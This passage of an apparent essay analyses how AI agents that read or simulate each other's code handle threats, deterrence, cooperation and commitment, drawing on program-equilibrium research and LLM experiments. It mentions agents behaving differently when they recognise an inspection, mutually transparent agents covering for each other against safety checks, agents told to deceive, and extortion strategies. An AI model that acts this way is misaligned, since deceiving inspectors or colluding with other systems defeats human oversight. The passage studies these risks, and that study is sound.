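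A poker player's bluff works in the same way. In a simplified game with $100 in the pot, one player holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. This player may bet $100, and the opponent then either folds or pays $100 to see the hand. The best rule is to bet every strong hand and half of the worthless ones. A third of the bets are then bluffs, so even an opponent who knows the rule can only break even by paying $100 for a one-third chance to win $200. The player who bets earns $75 on average, compared with $50 if there were no betting.

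But suppose the opponent can run an exact copy of the player, including the random draw that decides whether it bluffs, without seeing the cards. The copy shows whether the player would bluff this time if its hand were worthless. The opponent pays to see the hand if the player would bluff and folds otherwise. The player's average drops back to $50, which removes the whole gain from bluffing.

The normal incumbent's bluff in the 20-town game depends on hiding its type. A copy of the incumbent reveals that type by yielding to the 20th entrant, however unpredictable its other choices are. A good source of randomness therefore can't protect the incumbent's reputation, though it can protect the poker player from an opponent with a copy.

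## Agents that read or simulate each other

So far, only the entrant could inspect the incumbent's agent, and it used what it learned to choose its best reply. If both agents can read each other's code, each can also make its behaviour depend on the other's code. The incumbent's agent could yield to some entrants' programs and fight others, and the entrant's agent could be just as selective.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models agents reading each other's code as a game between their owners. Each owner submits a program that reads the other owner's program and then chooses an action. The idea builds on John von Neumann's point that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither owner could gain by submitting a different one. The owners can't replace their programs after submitting them,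 so any threat in the code is binding.

Tennenholtz's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, which most later work also uses. Two players each cooperate or defect. In the version used here, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with −1. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so in the ordinary game both defect. Now suppose that both owners submit this program:

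```
if the other program's text is the same as this one's: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate. An owner who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 0 instead of 2.

### Which outcomes become possible

Tennenholtz generalises this example into a folk theorem. In economics, folk theorems are results about repeated games, where players can sustain many different outcomes by threatening to punish deviations in later rounds. Programs that read each other can sustain many outcomes in a game played only once, because they detect a deviation before anyone acts.

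Under the theorem, a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest that the others can force on it. In the proof, all owners submit the same text, which lists each player's agreed action and the punishment that the others will use against any player whose text is different.

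In the one-town chain-store game, the minmax payoff is 0 for both sides. The incumbent can hold the entrant to 0 by fighting any entry, and the entrant can hold the incumbent to 0 by entering. The theorem therefore covers deterrence, accommodated entry and compromises between them.

| Outcome | Incumbent's program | Entrant's program | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fight any entry | Stay out | 0 | 2 |
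| Accommodated entry | Yield | Enter | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise | Yield if the texts match, otherwise fight | Enter half the time if the texts match, otherwise always enter | ½ | 1 |

The programs in the first two rows don't need to read anything. In the compromise, both owners submit the same text, which covers both roles. An owner that submits a different text gets at most 0, because the other's program responds by fighting if the entrant deviated and by always entering if the incumbent did. Other compromises differ in how often the entrant enters.

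None of these equilibria depends on doubt about the incumbent's type. But the entrant can commit in the same way as the incumbent. If its program enters the market regardless of the incumbent's code, the incumbent's best reply is to yield. Mutual transparency therefore makes both sides' threats credible, and the theorem doesn't predict which will prevail. If each owner commits to its own preferred outcome, the result is a price war.

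### Matching the other program's text

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own source code is easy to implement but very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect against it, even though the comment doesn't affect how the program runs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner can add a list of other acceptable source texts, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

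In the prisoner's dilemma, players whose programs fail to match lose only what they would have gained by cooperating. They lose more when the programs contain threats. With the compromise programs in the table, a stray comment breaks the match, so the entrant enters for certain, the incumbent fights, and both get −1. If this happens with probability m, the entrant's expected payoff is ½(1 − m) − m. When m is above 1/3, the entrant would do better to stay out of the market altogether.

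### Searching for a proof

A program can instead try to prove what the other program will do. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs like this one:

```
search all proofs of up to k characters
if one proves "the other program cooperates with this one": cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

This program, called the suspicious program here, never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Two copies of it cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although the reasoning seems circular because each copy has to prove that the other will find a proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the program would do against a copy of itself, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

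The two copies cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a sentence would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the sentence itself. Take the sentence "both copies cooperate". If it had a short enough proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the sentence would be true. The proof system can establish this conditional from the code, so by Löb's theorem a proof of the sentence exists, and both copies find it. Barasz and colleagues give this argument for idealised programs with no limit on proof length, and credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The two programs still cooperate if their texts differ, for example by a stray comment, or if they are written in different programming languages.

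The same theorem can also lead programs to defect. Consider a trusting program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Critch and colleagues show that two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, because a proof that both copies defect would make them both defect, and the theorem then implies that such a proof exists. They suggest that the same could happen to organisations that cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. Such organisations should consider adopting the suspicious default before they reveal their inner workings.

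If the suspicious program meets the trusting one, the suspicious one defects and the trusting one cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved this, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since the suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

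Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that the suspicious program cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It learns about an opponent by checking how that opponent treats a third party, much as an entrant can learn the incumbent's type by asking a copy of the incumbent about the 20th town.

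### Proofs and threats

Löb's theorem also applies to the chain-store game, although the following application is not a published result. Suppose both programs search for proofs before anyone moves.

| Entrant's program | Incumbent's program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter only with a proof that the incumbent will yield | Yield only with a proof that the entrant will enter | Entry and yielding |
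| Stay out only with a proof that the incumbent will fight | Fight only with a proof that the entrant will stay out | Deterrence |

In the first pair, the entrant's default is to stay out and the incumbent's is to fight, yet the entrant enters and the incumbent yields. In the second, the entrant's default is to enter and the incumbent's is to yield, yet the entrant stays out. Each result occurs because a proof of it would make it true.

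Neither pair is a program equilibrium, however. The incumbent's owner would do better against the first entrant by submitting a program that always fights. Nobody can prove that such a program will yield, so the entrant would stay out and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 0. The entrant's owner would do better against the second incumbent by submitting a program that always enters, which would get 1 instead of 0. Proof search lets programs recognise commitments, but an owner can still gain by committing unconditionally against a program that only responds to proofs.

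The entrant's default also determines whether an incumbent can deter it with unreadable code. An entrant that stays out unless it can prove that the incumbent will yield also stays out when it can't understand the incumbent's code, even if that code contains no threat. To deter an entrant that enters unless it can prove that the incumbent will fight, the incumbent must make its threat easy to verify. Critch and colleagues note the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma, where the suspicious program rewards only cooperation that it can verify.

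Proof search has several practical weaknesses. If the limit on proof length is too low, a program can't prove even obvious facts. Critch and colleagues give the example of a trusting program limited to proofs of 10 characters. It cooperates with a program whose only instruction is to defect, because it can't prove that the other program will defect. A limit of a billion characters would be plenty, but the time needed to try every possible proof grows exponentially with the limit. A cleverer search could be much faster, and it would finish almost at once if somebody supplied the right proof to try first. The more serious problem for AI agents is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network.

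Some threats are also hard to prove even when the code is clear. Duclaux and colleagues show that a proof that a search has failed can be longer than the search's own limit. An incumbent that fights whenever it fails to find some proof may therefore be certain to fight, while the entrant can't prove this within the entrant's own limit. If that entrant enters by default, both sides lose 1 in a fight the threat was meant to prevent. An incumbent that wants to deter such entrants should write its threat as a plain instruction to fight.

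### Simulation with a chance of stopping

A program can also run the other program to see what it does, which works even when the code is hard to interpret. If both programs do this, though, each simulation starts another one and the process never ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem by giving the program a small chance of acting without simulating:

```
with probability 5%: cooperate
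otherwise: run the other program against this one and copy its action
```

Suppose a program cooperates unconditionally 5% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations is 19 long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, and each program before it copies that choice, so the two real programs always cooperate. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.15 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

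*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two limits of this design. With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If each simulation has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 more on average, so the number of simulations can grow without end. Each program also receives only the last action of the program it simulates, which excludes equilibria that need a longer memory.

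Simulating only one other player, chosen at random, doesn't always help. In one example, two players can each either cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. The third player can punish either of them by transferring 3 from that player to the other. If it simulates one player and sees a defection, it can't tell whether that player defected first or was retaliating against the other, so it doesn't know whom to punish.

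Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers, which tells each program how many steps of simulation to run:

```
T = how many numbers come before the first one below 5%
for each step from 1 to T:
    run all the programs as if they were at that step
    record their actions
choose an action based on the whole record
```

A shared list lets the programs agree on who is at which step, so the process ends, and each program sees everything that happened at earlier steps. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs with a shared list. It holds for any number of players and covers all payoffs that give each player strictly more than its minmax payoff. They also show that without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve all the payoffs covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

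### How a record reappears inside the simulations

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study a version where the agents watch a single simulation together. A device, perhaps run by a trusted third party, holds copies of both agents. Before the real agents act, it shows them a simulation of their own situation, in which the simulated agents may also watch a simulation first. At each level, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device refuses to go deeper:

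```
to produce the record:
    with probability 1%: start with an empty record
    otherwise: produce the record one level down
    show the record to both agents, let them act, and add their actions
```

Only the real agents' actions, which are added last, determine payoffs. The simulated agents care about what happens in reality and can't tell they are simulated.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation finishes first, so its actions come first in the record, like the first round of a repeated game, and reality corresponds to the last round. If p is the chance of going one level deeper, reality comes after t simulated rounds with probability (1 − p)pᵗ. In an infinitely repeated game with discount factor p, an agent gives this same weight to the round that follows t earlier ones, once the weights are scaled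 to add up to 1. Any pair of plans therefore earns the same expected payoffs in both games. The equivalence also holds from an agent's own point of view, because however many simulated rounds it has seen, the chance that it is the real one is 1 − p, here 1%.

A single simulation with no further simulations inside it wouldn't make agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will see what they do next, so they defect.

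In the one-town chain-store game, the device lets a normal incumbent make a credible threat to fight, even though it has no real history and the entrant has no doubt about its type. Suppose the entrant stays out as long as the record shows no yielding, and always enters otherwise. An incumbent that faces entry for the first time has a 1% chance of being real and a 99% chance of being simulated. If it is real, fighting gives it −1. If it is simulated, the fight goes into the record, later entrants stay out, and the real incumbent gets 2. Fighting is therefore worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 = 1.97, while yielding is worth 0. Fighting is at least as good as yielding when the chance of being simulated is at least 1/3, which is also the threshold for the discount factor of an impatient incumbent in an endless series of towns.

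The incumbent builds this record in simulations run moments before the real decision. The record deters entry because no round is known to be the last. If everyone knows that the device will run at most 20 simulations, an incumbent that has seen all 20 knows that it is facing the real decision, so it yields. By Selten's backward induction, it then yields in every earlier simulation too, and the threat disappears.

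The device also allows the unpleasant outcomes of repeated games, such as extortion. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, one agent insists on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10. If the partner ever refuses, the extorting agent defects from then on. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above and a 1% chance of stopping, the extorting agent gets about 2.1 and its partner about 1.7. The partner gives in because refusing would leave it with almost nothing. More extreme demands can also succeed, as long as the partner gets slightly more than its minmax payoff.

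Kovařík and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because all the players have to agree to use it and would refuse if they expected it to leave them worse off. In the chain-store game, this veto would protect an entrant that would otherwise enter without a fight. That entrant already gets its maximum payoff of 1, so it has no reason to watch simulations that might deter it. The veto is less useful to a player whose agent others can copy and run without permission.

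The agents must also be unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues are confident that this can be done in simple settings, such as two donors who submit small programs to a third party that decides how much each will give. If the agents had to make the payments from their owners' online bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing copy of the bank's systems.

### When agents see each other only partly

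Duclaux and colleagues study partial transparency and first identify when it makes no difference. That is the case when each owner can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whichever action the owner prefers. If nobody randomises, the outcomes of program equilibria are then the Nash equilibria of the ordinary game, which rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

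By the same reasoning, the compromise in the chain-store game disappears, because the entrant could switch to a program that looks the same but always enters. Deterrence is still possible, but it then depends on what the entrant expects, as it did with secret contracts.

They also ran an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma with eight hand-written programs, including the suspicious and trusting ones and others that always cooperate or always defect. With full transparency, they found three groups of equilibria, in which the programs cooperate always, sometimes or never. To see which would emerge, they simulated populations where programs that earn more than the average become more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, though the mix of surviving programs varied, and in some only the suspicious program was left. In a few variants of the experiment, 96% to 98% of populations reached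 full cooperation.

Each program then received only a blurred view of its opponent, as probabilities over the eight programs. Transparency was the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this view removed. A program cooperated if the probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with reached a set threshold. When the threshold was 80% and the blur depended on how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. When the threshold was 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. A threshold of 100% required full transparency.

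Duclaux and colleagues worry about this cooperation because some safety methods rely on AI agents to check one another, and agents that cooperate might cover up for each other instead. The experiment is less informative about threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation helps both players. In the chain-store game, moving from accommodated entry to deterrence helps the incumbent but hurts the entrant, so there is no reason to expect greater transparency to favour one outcome in the same way.

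### Experiments with language models

Programs used to be poor at reading each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs for the prisoner's dilemma received their opponents' code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models can now read other programs' code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% after they replaced every name with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, which suggests that a threat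 to fight some of the time would be harder to read than a threat to always fight.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each match had 10 stages, and the researchers repeated each pairing 10 times. At every stage, the programs played 10 rounds of a game and could read each other's code while playing. The agents then saw the opponent's code and the results before writing their next programs. The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

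The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. All three kinds of agent (cooperative, deceptive and plain payoff-maximising) generally earned most against the cooperative ones. In simulated evolution based on these payoffs, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The plain payoff maximisers took over in a second game, where players collect coins on a grid.

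The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. The agents still reacted to each other, but mostly when rewriting their programs between stages. This is closer to learning from a record than to what Tennenholtz's programs do, which is adjust to each other before anyone has acted. Code was visible throughout these matches, so the comparisons between kinds of agent don't show what effect visibility had.

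*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using readable code in place of opaque neural networks. In this method, a language model reads an opponent's code and repeatedly improves its own program in response. The paper reports that the method works in several coordination games and in a foraging task, where the agents benefit from working together.

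Glass uses strategies written in plain English instead of code. Nine strategies, each a short document, played a game where one side either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model read both documents and decided what the first strategy would do to the second. The most successful strategy was to share with exactly those that would share in return. Eight of the nine strategies, counting itself, shared with it. Five shared with the strategy that always shares, and only one shared with the strategy that never shares.

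This comes close to deterrence, because a strategy that takes from others loses income as soon as they read its document. Two of the strategies also punished on behalf of others. One took from any strategy that was generous to exploiters, and the other took from any strategy that would exploit the unconditionally generous, so each punished the other.

These experiments mostly test cooperation. In Glass's game, withholding a share benefits the withholder, whereas an incumbent loses by fighting. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing conflict. In its baseline game, two language-model agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and each writes a message and some private reasoning. Attacking an agent that does nothing gives the best payoff, and being attacked while doing nothing gives the worst. But the agents don't see each other's code, and the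 first attack ends the game, so an attacked agent can never retaliate.

A direct test of deterrence could use the one-town game, with language models as incumbents and entrants. Some entrants would see nothing about the incumbent, some would see that it was free to choose and had normal goals, and some would see that it had an instruction to fight that nobody could change. If the theory is right, entrants should enter when they see normal goals and stay out when they see the fixed instruction, even though neither incumbent has fought before.

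## When both sides can bind themselves

A fixed instruction to fight deters an entrant only if the entrant is still free to decide. If the entrant is bound to a program that always enters, an incumbent that hasn't bound itself does best to yield.

Inspecting a rival before deciding can therefore be a weakness. An agent that does so gives way to any rule it finds already fixed, and a rival who knows this has good reason to fix one. The advantage goes to the side that commits without looking, even if it deploys its agent later. Suppose in January the incumbent deploys an agent that reads each entrant's code and makes its best reply. In June an entrant arrives with a program that always enters. The entrant wins because the incumbent's program left its decision open until it had read the entrant's code.

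If both sides reason this way, both may bind, and the following calculation (not a published result) shows how often. Each owner chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either to bind its agent or to let it look at the other agent and respond. A bound incumbent fights any entry, and a bound entrant always enters. If neither binds, a coin toss determines who yields. The entrant's payoff comes first in each pair.

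| | Entrant binds | Entrant looks |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent binds | Price war: −1, −1 | Entrant stays out: 0, 2 |
| Incumbent looks | Incumbent yields: 1, 0 | Coin toss: ½, 1 |

In two of the three equilibria, one side binds and the other looks. In the third, both randomise between binding and looking. If the incumbent binds with probability x, the entrant expects 1 − 2x from binding and (1 − x)/2 from looking, which are equal when x is 1/3. If the entrant binds with probability y, the incumbent expects 2 − 3y from binding and 1 − y from looking, which are equal when y is 1/2. Both therefore bind, and fight, one time in six. Each program is open to inspection once its owner has chosen it, but this doesn't prevent a fight when neither program responds to what it reads. The entrant averages 1/3 and the incumbent 1/2, less than the 1/2 and 1 they would get by always tossing the coin.

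The one-in-six chance of a fight depends on each side correctly judging how often the other binds itself. The incumbent prefers to bind whenever it thinks the entrant binds less than half the time, and the entrant prefers to bind whenever it thinks the incumbent binds less than a third of the time. If both slightly underestimate how often the other binds, both will bind and a fight is certain. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting. Each owner thinks the other has probably sent a program that will give way to a fixed demand, so each sends a program that insists on the owner's preferred time. Neither program gives way, so no meeting takes place, even though the assistants can read each other's code perfectly.

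### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could face this problem with far more at stake. The argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. The group would do better if every agent thought for longer first, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least.

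In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over conflict. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. The two solutions can differ widely even in the one-town game. If failure to agree means a price war, the entrant gets in 25% of the time under the Nash solution and 43% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. An incumbent bound to the first figure and an entrant bound to the second would end up in a price war, because each would see the other's demand as bullying.

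Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI systems might not avoid disaster as well as people, who also make threats. An AI system can make a lifelong vow by altering its code, others can more easily believe the vow, and the system may worry less about inviting later bullies if it expects to meet few powerful agents. This is an argument from examples, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The calculation above also gives some reason to doubt that it is. If a price war cost each side 10 instead of 1, the incumbent would bind itself one time in 21 and the entrant one time in 11, so they would fight once in 231 games. Agents with accurate beliefs take more care when conflict is worse, so the worry is about agents that commit before their beliefs are accurate.

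One defence is for an agent to avoid learning anything about the other side until it has committed. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed this in 2025, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The defence protects an agent from being pushed around, but two agents that both use it can still bind themselves to incompatible demands.

### Conditional commitments and refusing threats

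Agents that can read each other's code could make their commitments conditional. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), a plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could have added a clause withdrawing its demand if the other AI's demand was incompatible. But an AI that expects the other to exploit this clause by demanding more will leave it out. In the chain-store game, an incumbent bound to fight "unless the entrant is bound too" is equivalent to one that checks the entrant's commitment before deciding whether to fight.

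A mutual condition works better. In the compromise between matching programs, each side's program would toss the coin if the two programs match and otherwise carry out its threat. This assumes that the owners can read and match each other's programs and that they agree on the coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that if each side expects to win, no such compromise looks like an improvement to both. For example, an incumbent that is sure the entrant will back down expects a payoff of 2 without the coin toss and 1 with it.

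Another reply is to refuse threats. An entrant that never gives way to a bound incumbent is itself bound, so it runs the same risk of a price war. A milder rule is to give way often, but not often enough to make the threat worthwhile. Suppose the entrant stays out 65% of the time when it meets a bound incumbent. The incumbent then averages 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 = 0.95 from binding, slightly less than the 1 it would get from the coin. If the incumbent yields to a bound entrant only 70% of the time, the entrant averages 0.4 from binding, instead of 0.5. Once each knows the other's rule, neither binds. If one binds anyway, they fight about a third of the time, rather than every time as they would if neither ever gave way.

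The rule assumes that both sides have roughly the same idea of a fair outcome, and that the agent will enter 35% of the time even when staying out would give it a higher payoff. The other side also has to learn of the rule before committing to a threat. DiGiovanni objects that the threatener may have committed earlier, when it expected a different rule, even though it may be irrational to threaten an agent known to follow this one. In that case, the entrant's refusal can't prevent the threat and lowers the entrant's payoff by 0.35 on average. The objection convinces me that refusal alone doesn't solve the problem, but it doesn't count against the advice to publish such a rule early.

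### Bargaining as if a clash still cost the same

The other replies try to prevent a clash, but the two sides could also agree beforehand to limit the damage from one. Suppose that if both agents bind, they fight a brief price war that costs each side 0.1 instead of 1. If the owners then choose afresh whether to bind, the incumbent binds 83% of the time and the entrant 91%, so they fight in three games out of four. Both sides' average payoffs are below 0.1, which is worse than under the original price war, because the smaller loss makes the owners more willing to risk a fight.

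A safe Pareto improvement avoids this. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, however they would have bargained without it. Here, the agents would still choose as if a fight reduced each side's payoff by 1, so they would still fight one time in six, but each fight would actually reduce it by only 0.1. The entrant's average payoff rises from 0.33 to 0.48 and the incumbent's from 0.5 to 0.65. Neither is worse off in any outcome than it would have been without the change, so they don't need to agree about who would have won.

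Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea of safe Pareto improvements with an example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission, and if both commissions send troops, the resulting war gives each country a payoff of −3. The countries can instead tell their commissions that they may send only an unarmed leader, not troops, and that they should treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The actual payoff from such a clash is 1 for each country. If each commission would have sent troops a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

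The result assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The instructions must also be public, binding and conditional on the other side giving matching ones. In the chain-store version, an incumbent that secretly told its agent always to bind would average 0.95 instead of 0.65. In the agenda, DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't lead the other side to demand more, but leaves open how they would check.

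Surrogate goals are a related idea that requires only one side to change its agent. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016. An entrant might train its agent to dislike some harmless event as much as a price war. An incumbent could then threaten to cause that event instead, which would influence the agent just as much and cost the incumbent less to carry out. The agent must not give in more readily than before, and the change probably has to come before any other bargaining commitments.

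DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether owners with definite beliefs about each other would choose such arrangements. In their model, each program has a default plan and a list of outcomes it would accept instead if the defaults clash. They prove that, under certain assumptions, owners never lose by accepting enough alternatives to guarantee each side the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the one-town game, that payoff is 0 for each side, as if each had given way. The main assumption is that nobody bargains harder against a program because it is willing to renegotiate. That looks doubtful, since a side has no reason not to bind itself if a clash leaves it no worse off than giving way. DiGiovanni's agenda acknowledges the problem and suggests making the offer conditional.

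Players have more options if they can use money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let them sell an outsider a contract that pays out when the players do badly as a group. In the one-town game, the two sides earn the most in total, 2, when the entrant stays out. They could agree that the entrant will always stay out, and each write "bind" or "look" on a slip of paper to decide the payments. Each side ends up with what the race would have given it, and the outsider gets the rest, which is 4 if both slips read "bind". At the frequencies above, the contract is worth 7/6 on average. If the outsider pays that much and the two sides split it equally, the entrant averages 11/12 and the incumbent 13/12. A real incumbent that paid rivals to stay out would face scrutiny from competition authorities. The scheme also assumes that the outsider can't influence the slips and that the sale doesn't change how the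 players choose. In tests on random two-player games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments between players made safe improvements much more common, but also made it harder to agree on which one to use.

### Fights over hidden information

In the race, both sides know all the payoffs and both can commit. Economists and political scientists usually attribute costly conflict to other causes. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when some settlement would leave both better off, and found two main answers. States have private information about their strength and resolve and reason to misrepresent it, or they can't commit to keeping a settlement.

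The two causes need different remedies. If an entrant fights its way in because it wrongly thinks a tough incumbent is bluffing, evidence about the incumbent's type would have prevented the fight. If it rejects a small share of the market because the incumbent could drive it out next year, it needs a binding promise, and more information about the incumbent's current goals won't help. The one-in-six price war fits neither description well. There, the two sides lack a joint commitment made before their separate ones, and making separate commitments easier increases the danger.

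Proving strength can be risky. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that must decide whether to accept its rival's offer to divide some territory. The rival thinks the country is probably weak and offers less than a strong country would accept, so if the country is strong, it fights. It could prove its strength by letting in inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The rival would then attack there, which it wouldn't risk if it had to guess. So the strong country keeps the inspectors out, and the war goes ahead.

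With conditional disclosure, the country reveals its secrets only to a rival whose program is already committed to dividing the territory according to true strength and not exploiting the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitment devices of this kind can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure if the others punished it and disclosed nothing to it. These payoffs include every efficient outcome. They also build a version from programs that simulate each other, but this version is slightly exploitable.

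An agent would still refuse to disclose a secret to a counterpart that isn't bound, or whose commitments it can't verify, as might happen when two developers build their systems independently. Sharing its program may also reveal the secret before any condition on disclosure applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed box that releases only what the agents' rules allow.

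Some agents profit when others are unsure of their type. The normal incumbent in the 20-town game earns 28 by bluffing and nothing once its type is known, so it would rather not disclose it. But staying silent may reveal its type anyway. If every tough incumbent can prove its type, all of them will, because proof also deters the last six entrants. Entrants then take any silent incumbent for a normal one. Economists call this unravelling, and it can fail when proof is costly or when observers aren't sure that an agent could provide it. If half of the tough incumbents couldn't prove their type, a silent incumbent would still have a reputation of about 0.5%, which is enough to deter the first 13 entrants. A normal incumbent would then earn 26 by bluffing instead of 28.

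### Does transparency invite extortion?

The case that transparency reduces conflict is strongest when each side can read the other's agent and bind its own before either has committed alone. Conditional disclosure then addresses hidden strength and binding programs address broken promises, the two causes of conflict Fearon identifies. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds that would each rather pay for local street cleaning but would both gain if both gave to climate charities. With readable code, each can give on condition that the other does. Transparency also makes it easier to deter blackmail. A person may have to refuse blackmail and suffer for it a few times to become known for refusing, whereas a blackmailer who reads in an agent's code that it ignores threats has no reason to threaten it.

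The opposing argument is that threatening someone who might not give in is dangerous for the blackmailer, and this danger protects even people who would have given in. Suppose 60% of entrants are bound to enter and the rest look and respond. An incumbent that can't tell them apart averages 0.2 by binding and 0.4 by looking, so it doesn't bind, and the responsive entrants get their coin toss, worth 1/2 on average. If the incumbent can read each entrant's program first, it binds against only the responsive ones. It then gets 2 from each of them without ever having to fight, and their average falls to 0. An extorter with a copy of the agent to experiment on could also search for the largest demand the agent will meet.

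This second case seems the stronger one when only one side can be inspected. That could easily happen with AI agents, because anyone can buy a widely sold agent and test it in private while revealing nothing about their own. The responsive entrants could protect themselves by making a visible binding commitment too, but if an incumbent has already bound itself without inspecting them, the result is a price war.

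## Whether the agent inspected is the agent that acts

An entrant can predict the response to its entry by inspecting the incumbent's agent only if that agent is the one that will respond. An incumbent could show entrants a program that fights every entry and then run one that yields. In the one-town game, an entrant that has read the fighting program stays out if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that this program will act. If successful entry brought the entrant 9 instead of 1, the incumbent would have to convince it that the chance was at least 90%.

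The owner can mislead an inspector by running a different model from the one inspected, giving the agent instructions or information that entrants haven't seen, or changing or overruling the agent later. Even if the owner does none of this, the agent may recognise an inspection and behave differently during it.

### Running a different model

Customers of AI companies already face this problem. Most of them exchange text with a model through an API and can't see which model answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined resellers that offer well-known models without saying how they get access to them. The study tested 24 endpoints, each a particular model sold by one of three resellers, and compared their answers to set questions with those of known models. Eleven appeared to be a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, requests for OpenAI's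 GPT-5 got answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, so false positives can hardly explain eleven failures.

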